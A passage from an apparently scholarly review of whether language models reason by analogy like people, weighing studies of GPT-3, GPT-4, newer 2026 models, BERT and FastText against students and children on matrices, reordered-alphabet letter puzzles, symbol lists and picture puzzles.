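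A shared order of difficulty can also arise without a shared method. Any solver that gets each rule right 90 per cent of the time will solve 90 per cent of one-rule problems, 81 per cent of two-rule problems and 73 per cent of three-rule problems, because each added rule is another chance to make a mistake. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, suggest that people also write down fewer solutions to complex problems because they find them hard, which leaves a model with less to learn from. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would produce the same correlation even if the model worked nothing like a person.

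What is hard for people also tends to be hard for models on tasks that have little to do with analogy. *HUME* (2025) reports an average rank correlation of 0.52 between people's scores and those of nine language models across 19 combinations of task and language. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models were generally more accurate on puzzles that more people had solved. One of them, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18 per cent of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong and 47 per cent of those for which all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the puzzles for which all three were wrong, so a model can share people's order of difficulty and still do much better than they do.

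Such agreement is not inevitable. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examined models that mark short written answers and found that they did not reliably do badly on the questions where human markers disagreed. A correlation of 0.70 is therefore informative, but it is weak evidence for a human-like process because so many other explanations also predict it.

The paper's best evidence that GPT-3 resembles the students comes from a separate experiment, in which 47 students and GPT-3 got the matrices from easiest to hardest. Both did much better on complex problems after starting with easier ones. Both also did worse on one simple type, where digits rise in steps, when it followed problems in which the same three digits reappear in each row. The researchers think both were carrying over the earlier rule. This is stronger evidence than a general decline on harder problems, because an otherwise easy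 problem became harder for both, apparently for the same reason. But GPT-3 might have repeated the earlier rule only because it continues patterns in the text before it.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 might work in a fundamentally different way from people, for instance by solving a whole matrix at once instead of breaking it into parts. Hodel and West argue that comparisons with people can't settle whether a model can reason about new problems. They point out that adults would outscore children on these tests, yet nobody would conclude that children can't reason by analogy. This is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof that an ability is missing, but it doesn't show that a high score is worthless as evidence, and Webb and colleagues base their argument on GPT-3's high scores.

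### The human pattern without the human score

In *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?*, Molly Petersen and Lonneke van der Plas trained BERT, a much weaker model than GPT-3, to recognize analogies, using 4,930 valid and invalid examples from the SAT, school worksheets, science and literary metaphor. They then tested it on the problems from Jones and colleagues, which it had not seen in training. Training raised BERT's accuracy from 53 to 69 per cent, compared with about 84 per cent for the students. Petersen and van der Plas write that the trained models "approach human performance".

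Scores on a two-option test overstate what a solver knows, because about half of all guesses are right. A solver who knows 38 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 69 per cent, while one who scores 84 per cent knows about 68 per cent. After adjusting for guessing, the training closed only about half the gap between BERT and the students.

Jones and colleagues systematically varied three features of these problems, which makes them well suited to comparing patterns of difficulty. The first was how closely the wrong option was linked to the third word. In tarantula:spider::bee:?, the answer is "insect", and the wrong option was either "hive", which is closely linked to "bee", or "yellow", which is less so. The second was the distance in meaning between the two pairs. The tarantula analogy is near, while wrench:tool::sad:mood is far. The third was the type of relation,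 which was category (a bee is an insect), composition (flour goes into a tortilla) or cause (a tornado brings destruction). Students did better on near analogies than on far ones, and better when the wrong option was less closely linked. They did best on category problems and worst on cause problems. Distance made a large difference on composition and cause problems, but no clear difference on category problems.

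Like the students, trained BERT did better on near analogies (75 per cent) than on far ones (62 per cent), but otherwise it showed little of their pattern. Its accuracy was almost the same for all three relations, and a tempting wrong option lowered it by only two points overall.

Petersen and van der Plas also tested FastText, the older set of word embeddings, without training it on analogies. They used much the same subtraction method as Ushio and colleagues. FastText scored 70 per cent, slightly more than trained BERT, and came much closer to the human pattern:

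| Type of problem | FastText (%) | Trained BERT (%) | Students did better on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near / far | 82 / 58 | 75 / 62 | near |
| Less / more tempting wrong option | 77 / 63 | 70 / 68 | less tempting |
| Category / composition / cause | 75 / 73 / 63 | 70 / 69 / 69 | category, then composition |

Like the students, FastText did equally well on near and far category problems. Each of those figures comes from only 20 problems, so the match may be partly luck. But some of it follows from how Jones and colleagues built the test. They chose near and far pairs, and tempting and less tempting options, by measuring how similarly words are used in text. FastText relies on the same kind of information, so these differences very likely affected its results.

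A method that subtracts lists of numbers can thus reproduce the order of difficulty that students show, while a model trained specifically to recognize analogies, with about the same score, does not. GPT-3 also did better on the near analogies in this set, which Webb and colleagues count among its similarities to people. FastText did better on them too, with a larger gap than trained BERT's, although it has no step that works out the relation.

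## Letter puzzles with a reordered alphabet

GPT-3 did better than the UCLA students on the simplest letter strings, but those puzzles used the alphabet in its usual order, which must have appeared many times in its training data. Two pairs of researchers reordered the alphabet and found that people could still solve the puzzles, while GPT models often could not. The psychologists who had tested GPT-3 replied that the new puzzles also require counting, which language models did badly. In 2026, a newer model solved nearly all of the new puzzles, but its success leaves much of the argument about GPT-3 and GPT-4 open.

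### One puzzle in four versions

Hodel and West shuffled the 26 letters into this order:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The solver sees this reordered alphabet with the puzzle and must use it instead of the usual one. The table shows the same kind of puzzle in both alphabets, with steps of one and two letters.

| Alphabet | Step | Example | New string | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | one | abcd → abce | ijkl | ijkm |
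| Usual | two | abcd → abcf | ijkl | ijkn |
| Reordered | one | xylk → xylw | tnjr | tnjq |
| Reordered | two | xylk → xylb | tnjr | tnja |

In every row, the last letter moves forward in the reordered alphabet. In the bottom row, k becomes b, which is two places after k. The letter two places after r is a, so the answer is tnja.

Researchers call such puzzles counterfactual tasks, a name that comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). That study changed a familiar assumption in each of several tasks, for instance by setting sums in base 9, where 5 + 6 = 12. A solver should do about as well on the altered tasks as on the usual ones if its method is general, and worse if its method depends on the usual conditions. The models in the study still beat chance on most of the altered tasks, so a drop in score can mean that a method transfers poorly rather than not at all.

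### Students hold steady and GPT-3 falls

Hodel and West tested 121 students at the University of Washington and the same version of GPT-3 that Webb and colleagues had used. Their puzzles involved six kinds of change: adding the next letter, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, removing a repeated letter, replacing a letter that is out of place, and sorting. Each student solved one puzzle of each kind in the usual alphabet with a step of one, in the usual alphabet with a step of two, and in the reordered alphabet with a step of two.

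The students did about equally well in all three conditions. With the reordered alphabet and a step of two, GPT-3 scored below 10 per cent on four of the six kinds of puzzle. It did about as well as before only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting. Hodel and West suggest that these were easier for GPT-3 because the solver only has to delete or rearrange letters already in the string.

The reordered puzzles in this comparison also used steps of two, which GPT-3 had trouble with even in the usual alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) avoided this problem in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* by using only steps of one. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and left the rest in place, making seven alphabets for each number. They also made two alphabets from ten symbols that are not letters.

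Across all these alphabets, including the usual one, 134 people recruited online got 75 per cent right. GPT-3 got 49 per cent, GPT-3.5 got 35 and GPT-4 got 45. People's accuracy stayed fairly level however many letters had moved, but the models' accuracy fell when letters moved and fell again with symbols. The averages slightly overstate how well the models did compared with people, because symbol puzzles made up 14 per cent of the people's answers and only 2 per cent of each model's.

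Lewis and Mitchell also tested whether the models could follow the new alphabets by asking which letter comes after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 99 per cent of the time, so misreading the alphabet doesn't explain its failures on the puzzles. GPT-3 was right only 76 to 85 per cent of the time when one of the two letters had moved, which may explain some of its failures.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes used the usual alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, a mistake that very few people made. This is fairly direct evidence that familiar sequences interfered with the task. In samples of wrong answers, 39 per cent of people's answers fitted another valid rule, such as "replace the last letter with j", compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. If these answers counted as correct, people would score about 85 per cent, GPT-4 about 57 and GPT-3 about 52, so strict marking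 does not explain the gap.

### Harder strings, matrices and stories

Lewis and Mitchell's longer study (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) added the harder letter strings from Webb and colleagues, with up to three generalizations. The table gives average accuracy over all the alphabets tested.

| Solver | No generalizations (%) | One (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
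| People | 75 | 36 | 32 | 26 |
| GPT-3 | 49 | 33 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 27 | 22 | 20 |

The first column almost certainly repeats the 2024 data rather than replicating the result, since it has the same number of human answers (1,876) and practically the same scores. In the second column, GPT-3 looks nearly level with people, but it was not tested on the symbol puzzles, where people's accuracy dropped substantially. On puzzles with three generalizations, both people and models did badly with every alphabet. It is therefore clear only for the simplest strings that people's accuracy holds steady while the models' accuracy falls.

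The digit matrices show the contrast more sharply. The GPT models started out ahead of people and then lost about 33 points when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank:

| Solver | Original (%) | Blank in a random position (%) | Symbols for digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 77 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81 | 48 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 81 | 48 | 79 |

GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it apparently understood the format. Replacing the digits with symbols, however, hardly hurt the models' performance, which suggests that they weren't relying on familiar runs of digits. This evidence is limited because the symbol version left out the problems in which digits rise or fall in steps, where familiar runs would help most.

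On the "far" story analogies, GPT-4 judged 31 of 36 correctly, or 86 per cent, against 78 per cent for people. But GPT-4, unlike people, did better when the correct story came first, which its overall score does not show. It got all 18 right in that order and 13 of 18 when the correct story came second, while people scored 78 per cent either way. The GPT-4 answers that Webb and colleagues had collected earlier show the same bias, with 16 right when the correct story came first and 11 when it came second.

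Lewis and Mitchell also reworded the correct stories, because many of them matched the source story sentence by sentence and a solver could have used that as a shortcut. GPT-4's correct answers fell from 31 to 26, which could be chance with so few stories. People's accuracy fell from 78 to 70 per cent, which probably isn't chance, given 720 answers in each condition. Lewis and Mitchell write that rewording should not affect a solver with robust analogy-making abilities, a standard that people also fall short of.

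Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3 owed its original scores to its training data. Lewis and Mitchell concluded more cautiously that GPT models often lack the robustness of people. The more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better. GPT-3's ability fails when someone moves a few letters, so it is not very general, contrary to what Webb and colleagues had written. But GPT-3 still solved about half of the simple puzzles across the new and old alphabets, far more than guessing would achieve on strings of four or five letters.

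### Had GPT-3 seen the puzzles before?

Hodel and West also raised the possibility of contamination. Letter-string puzzles have circulated since the 1980s, and Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review that GPT-3 might have trained on web pages discussing them. When Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for an example of such a puzzle, it produced some. They call this circumstantial evidence because ChatGPT had trained on more text than GPT-3.

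In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) pointed out that they had written many of their tests from scratch, including the digit matrices and the puzzles that go from letters to words, such as "cold cool warm". GPT-3 could not have memorized the answers to these problems because they did not exist when it was trained.

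This is a good answer to the charge that a model memorized the answers, but a model may also have learned a procedure that works only in a common format, which is a less direct kind of contamination. Results on the matrices with a moved blank suggest something like this, even though the matrices were new. Contamination in this broader sense is hard to separate from ordinary learning, since students also do better in formats they have practiced.

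### The counting explanation

Webb and colleagues had another explanation for the low scores on reordered alphabets. They argued that the solver has to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, which means counting along a list. Language models count badly, so GPT-4 might fail these puzzles even if it could reason by analogy.

To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. In one puzzle, qahv changes to qahm, and the task is to change kwbf in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program that looked up each letter's position in the reordered alphabet and found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17 (counting from zero). It stated the rule in words, that the last letter moves forward two places, and wrote more code to apply it, which gave the correct answer, kwbt. Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code or think about positions.

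For comparison, 99 people attempted six puzzles each with a step of one, and another 97 attempted six each with a step of two. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in the journal version of the reply, report that GPT-4 got 21.7 per cent right without code, far below people. With code, its accuracy did not differ detectably from people's. The code-running version scored 22.5 per cent when told not to use code, so the improvement came from the code and not from the different prompt. Letting GPT-4 reason step by step in words helped somewhat, but it still scored well below people.

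They also asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet. For distances of up to two places in either direction, it was right only 10.8 per cent of the time, worse than picking one of those distances at random.

The evidence for a "roughly human level" is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the code. The researchers had to mark the answers by hand, so they ran only 60 puzzles for each step size. By the error counts in the 2024 preprint, GPT-4 with code got 40 of 60 right with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two. The margin of error on each score is about 12 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a sizeable gap between GPT-4 and people. The averages also hide extreme differences between kinds of puzzle. The table shows how many of the ten puzzles of each kind GPT-4 solved with code.

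| Kind of change | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| Add the next letter | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |

The single right answer in the top row supports the counting explanation. GPT-4 used code to measure the step in that puzzle, but in the other nine it assumed a step of one without checking. In the bottom two rows, however, most of the wrong answers fitted another valid rule. For instance, if xklyw changes to xylkw, the intended rule is to sort the letters, which turns hrqaj into jrqah. But "swap the second and fourth letters" also fits, and gives haqrj.

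The people in this experiment did clearly worse with a step of two, averaging 51.5 per cent. Hodel and West's students had shown no such drop, perhaps because the two groups prepared differently. The students saw an example puzzle in the reordered alphabet and solved 18 puzzles, some of them in the usual alphabet. The online participants saw one example without the reordered alphabet and solved six puzzles for $3. How well people cope with an altered puzzle seems to depend on the instructions and practice they get, as we would expect from Millière and Rathkopf's example of the grammar test.

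### Is counting part of the analogy?

Hu and Frank describe a task demand as a feature of a test that makes it hard for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. Putting the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds such a demand because the solver must also interpret a story, whereas using larger numbers only makes the arithmetic itself harder. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of ignoring task demands and taking every failure as proof that the ability is missing.

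Whether counting is a side demand depends on what the letter puzzles are supposed to measure. Lewis and Mitchell argue that a solver doesn't need to convert letters into positions, such as knowing that b is the sixth letter of the reordered alphabet. The solver only needs to understand what "next" means in that alphabet, and GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter. They add that Douglas Hofstadter, who invented the puzzles, never meant them to involve arithmetic. These points concern how people should solve the puzzles and don't explain why GPT-4 failed.

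Both sides' results are valid and compatible. In the puzzle where xylk changes to xylw, a solver has to notice that w comes right after k in the reordered alphabet, and then find the letter that comes right after r. GPT-4 was good at finding the next letter when asked for it, but bad at working out how far apart two letters were, so it may have struggled to notice the relation in the example.

This only partly helps the defense of GPT-4, because finding the relation between the first two terms is a basic step in solving any analogy. However, Thibaut and French threw out trials in which children did not know the relation between the pictures, since those trials tested knowledge and not reasoning. By the same rule, we might set aside the puzzles in which GPT-4 fails to identify w as the letter after k. But the cases differ because a child who has never heard of a rudder can't learn about it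 from the test, whereas GPT-4 had the whole alphabet in its prompt.

Difficulty with counting is a more plausible explanation for errors on steps of two, where the solver has to measure a distance. Hodel and West's results are therefore more open to this explanation than Lewis and Mitchell's results on the simplest strings, which involved only steps of one.

Hu and Frank found that extra demands hurt smaller and less trained models most. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at finding the next letter but scored slightly lower on the reordered puzzles, which counts against the idea that finding the next letter was the main obstacle. However, Lewis and Mitchell suggest that training GPT-4 to chat may have made it worse at such puzzles, which would make the two models harder to compare. Hu and Frank did not test counting or the use of tools, so their results can't settle the question.

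Counting also can't explain the matrix results. GPT-4's score fell 33 points when the blank was moved, even though this adds no list to count along. Some other side demand may be responsible, such as having to fill in an item in the middle of a text when a model has mostly learned to continue from the end. But that explanation would need its own evidence, like the evidence Webb and colleagues gathered for counting. Otherwise, someone defending the models could explain away any failure by naming something else the task requires.

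### Is GPT-4 with code the same solver?

Webb and colleagues concede that people don't write programs to count letters. They argue that GPT-4's solution was still human-like in one respect, because people often solve an unfamiliar problem by turning it into a familiar one. GPT-4 received only the unfamiliar puzzle and converted it without help.

Lewis and Mitchell object to translating the letters into numbers because it restores the familiar pattern that the reordered alphabet was supposed to remove. If bfzt changes to bfzn, for example, the code turns the strings into 6 7 8 9 and 6 7 8 10, leaving an ordinary number series. They also point out that the code helped less with sorting and with replacing a letter, where a number series is less useful.

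In the journal version, Webb and colleagues write that GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions. In the worked example from their preprint, the code also carried out part of the solution by adding two to the last position and assembling the answer. The rule came from GPT-4 itself, which stated it after reading the positions.

The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 and a programming tool together could solve many analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 alone had the ability and that only counting held it back. A cleaner test would be to tell GPT-4 in words that w comes right after k and see whether it then got the answer without code. People could presumably run a finger along the alphabet on their screens, so it would also help to know what counts as a tool for them.

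GPT-4 might also have seen the reordered puzzles in training, because Hodel and West had published theirs before its training data ended. Webb and colleagues tested GPT-4 with code on a second reordered alphabet, and it scored nearly the same. They also tested an older GPT-4, whose training data ended before the puzzles came out, and without code it did about as badly as the newer one. The older model's result concerns only the low scores without code, but the second alphabet shows that GPT-4 with code had not simply memorized the answers.

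### Five newer models in 2026

Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models*, noted that nobody had systematically assessed newer systems such as GPT 5.2 on analogy and metaphor. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, filled part of that gap by giving five models the reordered-alphabet puzzles of Webb and colleagues, with 600 puzzles for each step size. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the other four were from Chinese companies.

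| Solver | Step of one (%) | Step of two (%) | Weakest kind with a step of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 | adding the next letter (93%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 | replacing a letter (48%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 | sorting (30%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 | replacing a letter (3%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 | replacing a letter (7%) |
| People, from the earlier study | – | 51.5 | – |

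"High effort" is a setting that lets GPT-5.4 reason more before it answers. At low effort, it scored 89.3 per cent on puzzles with a step of one. Long and colleagues mention no tool for running code, so the best models apparently no longer need one for these puzzles.

This shows that a reordered alphabet is not a permanent obstacle for language models, and anyone who took the results from GPT-3 and GPT-4 as a limit of the technology was wrong. Lewis and Mitchell's conclusions were about particular models. They changed "Large Language Models" in the title of their preprint to "GPT Models" for the journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*.

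We can't tell from the new scores why the older models failed. GPT-5.4 may count better, find relations better, or both, and it has more opportunity to check its work before answering. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately tested models that had to answer immediately. GPT-5.4's success is not evidence that GPT-3 had the same ability in 2023 but couldn't show it.

The low scores on replacing a letter also need careful interpretation, because Long and colleagues accepted only the official answer. In one of Hodel and West's puzzles, xlwrt changes to xlwft and the new string is tjphg. The official answer is tjqhg, since q belongs where the p is. But "put an f in fourth place" also fits the example, and gives tjpfg. On such puzzles with a step of two, GPT-4 with code gave ten wrong answers, and all ten fitted a valid alternative rule. Qwen's 3 per cent may likewise be due more to using a different rule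 than to being unable to find one. It averaged about 75 per cent on the other five kinds of puzzle.

The comparison with people is weak for the models in the middle of the table. Long and colleagues tested no people, and borrowed the human average of 51.5 per cent from the 97 online participants who had seen no example in the reordered alphabet. GPT-5.4 would very likely beat any plausible human average. But Qwen's 11-point lead could disappear if people had the preparation that Hodel and West gave their students, who did about as well on these puzzles as on the usual ones.

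All five models also worked with a single reordered alphabet, and the puzzles have been public since 2024 at the latest, so any of the models could have trained on them. Simple memorization is not the most likely explanation for GPT-5.4's score, since more reasoning raised it by ten points, and GLM-5.3 did badly although its makers had access to the same puzzles. Still, testing the models on a new alphabet would have largely removed the doubt, and it would have been easy because there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters.

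Long and colleagues did not give the models the same puzzles in the usual alphabet either, so nobody can calculate how much the reordering lowered their scores. For GPT-5.4 on puzzles with a step of one, the drop can't be more than about one point, because it got almost all of them right. GLM-5.3 scored 58.7 per cent, but it might have a near-perfect score in the usual alphabet or score about the same in any alphabet.

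## Eight-year-olds and models on unfamiliar symbols

The people who took the puzzles with reordered alphabets were all adults. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave easier letter-string puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine at a Dutch school, 62 adults and four language models. The children did as well with an invented list of keyboard symbols as with the usual alphabet, but every model did much worse on the symbols, and the best scored 19 percentage points below the children. But the models date from 2024 and had to answer in at most ten tokens, which left no room for written working.

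### The same item in letters and symbols

Everyone solved five items in each of three alphabets: Latin, Greek, and a list of symbols that begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. This is the first item in all three:

| Alphabet | Example | New string | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | a b → a c | g h | g i |
| Greek | α β → α γ | ζ η | ζ θ |
| Symbols | `* @` → `* %` | `~ $` | `~ {` |

In every row, the last character moves one place forward in its list. The other items involve doubled letters, moves of two places and moves backward.

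The paper prints the rest of the symbol list as `? = :`, which can't be what people saw. It contradicts the official answers to three of the five symbol items, so anyone who followed it would have scored at most 40 per cent, but the adults averaged 89. All five answers fit if the list ends in `= : )` instead. The models presumably received the correct list too. If they didn't, their symbol scores are too low.

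A researcher explained the task to the children aloud and called the Greek letters and the symbols "secret code letters". The models received the Greek letters as names ("alpha beta") because they could recite the alphabet in that form. So Greek was new only to the children, while the symbol list was new to both groups. Each model took the test about 55 times, with the letters in each item shifted by up to four places to make new versions.

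### Same average, different pattern

The table shows the percentage of items each group or model got right.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 | 58 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 | 38 |

The 19-point gap between the children and GPT-4o on the symbols has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the Greek items, only Gemma was clearly behind the children. GPT-4o and Claude had dropped to about the children's level, and Llama still scored eight points higher than the children, just within the margin of error.

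The children's scores were steady, and the data rule out a drop of more than about six points from Latin to symbols. But practice could have made up for a harder alphabet, because the five kinds of change came in the same order in each alphabet and the children had met them before they reached the symbols. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that familiarity with the letters makes no difference to children. It doesn't make the comparison with the models unfair, because each model also saw its own earlier questions and answers.

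Averaged over all three alphabets, GPT-4o and the children did equally well. They also found the same items hard:

| Kind of change | Children (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the last letter forward one place | 85 | 92 |
| Move it forward one place and double both letters | 75 | 73 |
| Move it forward two places | 52 | 45 |
| Move it forward one place and double it | 76 | 78 |
| Move the first letter back, with every letter in the new string doubled | 38 | 39 |

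The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, far higher than the 0.39 and 0.70 that Webb and colleagues reported for GPT-3 and students, though five items are too few to give a precise figure. The scores by alphabet show an important difference between GPT-4o and eight-year-olds that does not appear in this table. Without those scores, a reader might conclude that GPT-4o solves letter strings much as an eight-year-old does.

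### Why the models failed

Stevenson and colleagues first tested whether the models could identify the character one or two places before or after a given one in each alphabet. All the models did best with immediate neighbours. Claude did about equally well in all three alphabets, and GPT-4o did well in Latin and Greek, although both models' scores had dropped on the analogies. Llama had trouble with the symbols even on this task, which may be enough to explain its low score on the symbol analogies.

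The second check used analogies with a single rule, such as "if d changes to c, what does h change to?" All four models could apply every rule in the Latin alphabet. Doubling a character caused no trouble in any alphabet, since it doesn't depend on the order of the characters. With the symbols, all four models had trouble moving back or moving two places forward.

Claude could name the symbol before a given one, but it had trouble working out from an example that the puzzle required this. GPT-4 had a similar problem with reordered alphabets, where it could name the next letter but not say how far apart two letters were.

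Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models' idea of an alphabet as an ordered sequence does not transfer flexibly to unfamiliar lists. This seems too broad for Claude, which named the neighbours in a new list and could hardly have done so without treating the list as ordered. It seems to have trouble using the order when it isn't told which way to move. This explanation is tentative because each rule had only five questions, and a model that gets four right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 38 to 96 per cent.

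In a third check, described in an appendix, Stevenson and colleagues reordered the symbols to follow the numbers that computers assign to characters. Claude's score rose from 40 to 72 per cent, the same as its score on the Greek items in this check. Gemma's rose from 4 to 36 and Llama's from 20 to 28, while GPT-4o's stayed at 60. Each score is based on about 25 answers, but Claude's improvement is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

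Tables of characters in this order are common on the web, so the new list was probably more familiar to the models. Claude's improvement therefore fits the view that it relies on sequences from its training data. The improvement also means that a score on "symbols" can depend heavily on which list the researchers choose.

### What counts as a mistake

As with other letter strings, a literal rule such as "replace the last letter with c" also fits the examples. Almost none of the people's answers followed such a rule, but 5 to 21 per cent of each model's did. If we count these literal answers as correct, GPT-4o's average over the three alphabets rises from 65 to 78 per cent, well above the children's 66. Llama's rises to 68, Claude's to 63 and Gemma's to 59.

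This could matter for the main result, but the paper's breakdown of errors combines the three alphabets, so it doesn't show how many of the literal answers came from the symbol items. If about half of GPT-4o's did, counting them as correct would bring it level with the children on the symbols, so strict marking might explain its gap. Strict marking would not explain Llama's gap, because even if all of its literal answers came from the symbol items, counting them as correct would only bring it to about 51 per cent, still well behind the children.

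The children's mistakes were further from the official answers than the models'. The researchers counted how many characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer. On the hardest item, mmnn should become llnn. Six runs of GPT-4o gave lmmn, while three children wrote only mm. About 23 per cent of the children's answers fitted none of the researchers' categories, and another 5 per cent were blank. Some of these children may have lost track of the task or given up, in which case their scores slightly underestimate what they could do.

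### Ten tokens to answer

The procedure favored the models in several ways. They received a solved example, "if a changes to b, then j changes to k", which people had to solve themselves as practice. The researchers also tried five ways of wording the items for the models and used the one that worked best overall, but they didn't do this with the children's instructions. The models averaged 74 per cent with the best wording and 52 per cent with the worst. The four models were also each company's best among the 11 that the researchers tested.

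Letting the models see their earlier questions and answers helped them in general, but it may have hurt two of them on the symbols. In a smaller comparison, Llama got 20 per cent of the symbol items right with this history and 43 per cent without it. Gemma got 4 per cent with it and 20 per cent without. Even without the history, both would still have scored far below the children.

The ten-token limit was a more serious disadvantage for the models. A child can look along the list, notice that % comes right after @, and look for the symbol after $. A model can do something similar by writing out these steps, but ten tokens are barely enough for the answer. The test therefore compared children who could think before they answered with models that had to begin answering at once.

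The limit could also have cut some answers short. One of the Greek answers is "kappa kappa mu mu", and a model may split such names into several tokens. The limit probably didn't cut symbol answers short often, because the models' wrong answers there were typically only about two characters from the right ones.

We can't tell how much not writing out their working lowered the models' scores without a run at a longer limit. The evidence from reordered alphabets is mixed. Written reasoning helped GPT-4 only somewhat, but GPT-5.4, which reasons before it answers, solved nearly all the puzzles in the tests by Long and colleagues.

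As of early December 2026, no one seems to have retested Stevenson and colleagues' items with newer models. Given GPT-5.4's results, the best current models would probably beat the children on the symbols too, but this is a guess because Long and colleagues used letters and tested no children.

### "Children easily defeated AI"

The University of Amsterdam announced the study in December 2025, claiming that "children easily defeated AI". It called the four models some of "today's leading AI models", although they were more than a year old by then.

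The announcement reports scores of 67 per cent for the children and 34 per cent for AI. The 34 per cent is the four models' average on the symbols alone. On the Greek items the models averaged 60 per cent and the children 66. On the Latin alphabet the models did better than the children, with 73 per cent against 62, which the headline figures don't show.

The study gives little support for the university's further claim that the result is evidence of a fundamental difference between human and artificial reasoning. Larger models did much better on the symbols than smaller ones, which suggests a difference of degree that newer models might overcome. The paper says more carefully that "these LLMs" still struggle with transfer, but it also endorses the view that robust transfer is uniquely human, which tests of four models under a ten-token limit cannot establish.

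### Puzzles made of pictures

Two studies from 2024 compared models with children on visual analogies. In one, the museum study by Opiełka and colleagues, both young children and models often copied one of the grids they had been shown. Stevenson and colleagues looked for the same mistake in their letter-string problems and found almost none from either the eight-year-olds or the models. So a mistake that makes models look childlike on one test may be absent on another.

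The museum study also had a harder set of puzzles with larger grids. On these, 20 models averaged 12 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for children aged six to eight. The children's score was higher than the 50 per cent their age group had scored on the easier set. One likely reason is that younger children took the harder set only if they wanted to continue, so the keener ones may be overrepresented.

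Two of the harder puzzles had two valid solutions. One used the idea of inside and outside, and the other only required removing certain rows or columns. Of the valid answers people gave, 82 per cent used the first solution, but only one of the models' seven valid answers did. Seven answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a model can solve a puzzle in a different way from most people. The models may have treated the task as arithmetic because they received the grids as numbers. However, a version of GPT-4 that could process images did worse when it received the puzzles only as pictures.

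The other study, *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024), used pictures of toys and household objects. In a typical puzzle, one object becomes two, and the solver picks which of three pictures shows a different object changing in the same way. Other puzzles change an object's colour or size, rotate it, or turn it into its mirror image. The researchers gave ten puzzles each to 42 children aged three to five, and asked them what had changed and how before they picked a picture.

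OpenAI's o1, which the researchers added in a later version of the paper, did best of the four models but still scored below the children on changes in number and on mirror images. The models were usually good at recognizing what kind of change had occurred but worse at applying it to a new object, even when the researchers told them exactly what the change was. The children showed no such decline, but the questions about what had changed helped them. Another 20 children who weren't asked those questions did worse on the final step.

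Later scores on these puzzles vary widely. In *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 700 of them to three models. On the final step, choosing among three pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 87 per cent right, GPT-4o got 55 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 39, where guessing would score 33. Claude identified the kind of change 99 per cent of the time but usually chose the wrong picture, the same weakness the earlier models had and Gemini largely did not. Das and colleagues tested no children, and they warn that the models may have trained on the puzzles.

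*A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (jsalvasoler, 2025) describes a small network, built only for this task, that solved all the basic puzzles. Its developer trained it on more than a million examples, most of them generated by computer. The network turns each change into a list of numbers and picks the option whose list is closest to the example's, much as Turney's program did with pairs of words. A four-year-old can solve many of these puzzles after a single practice trial, so the network's perfect score shows very little about whether it learns or reasons as a child does.

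A much larger comparison also found that models with better scores don't always make more childlike mistakes. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that handle images and text with 1,547 children aged five to 12 in three countries on six cognitive tasks. More capable models were more like the children in which tasks and items were hard for them. But on several tasks, smaller models made mistakes more like those of younger children.

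## Open-ended analogies rated by people

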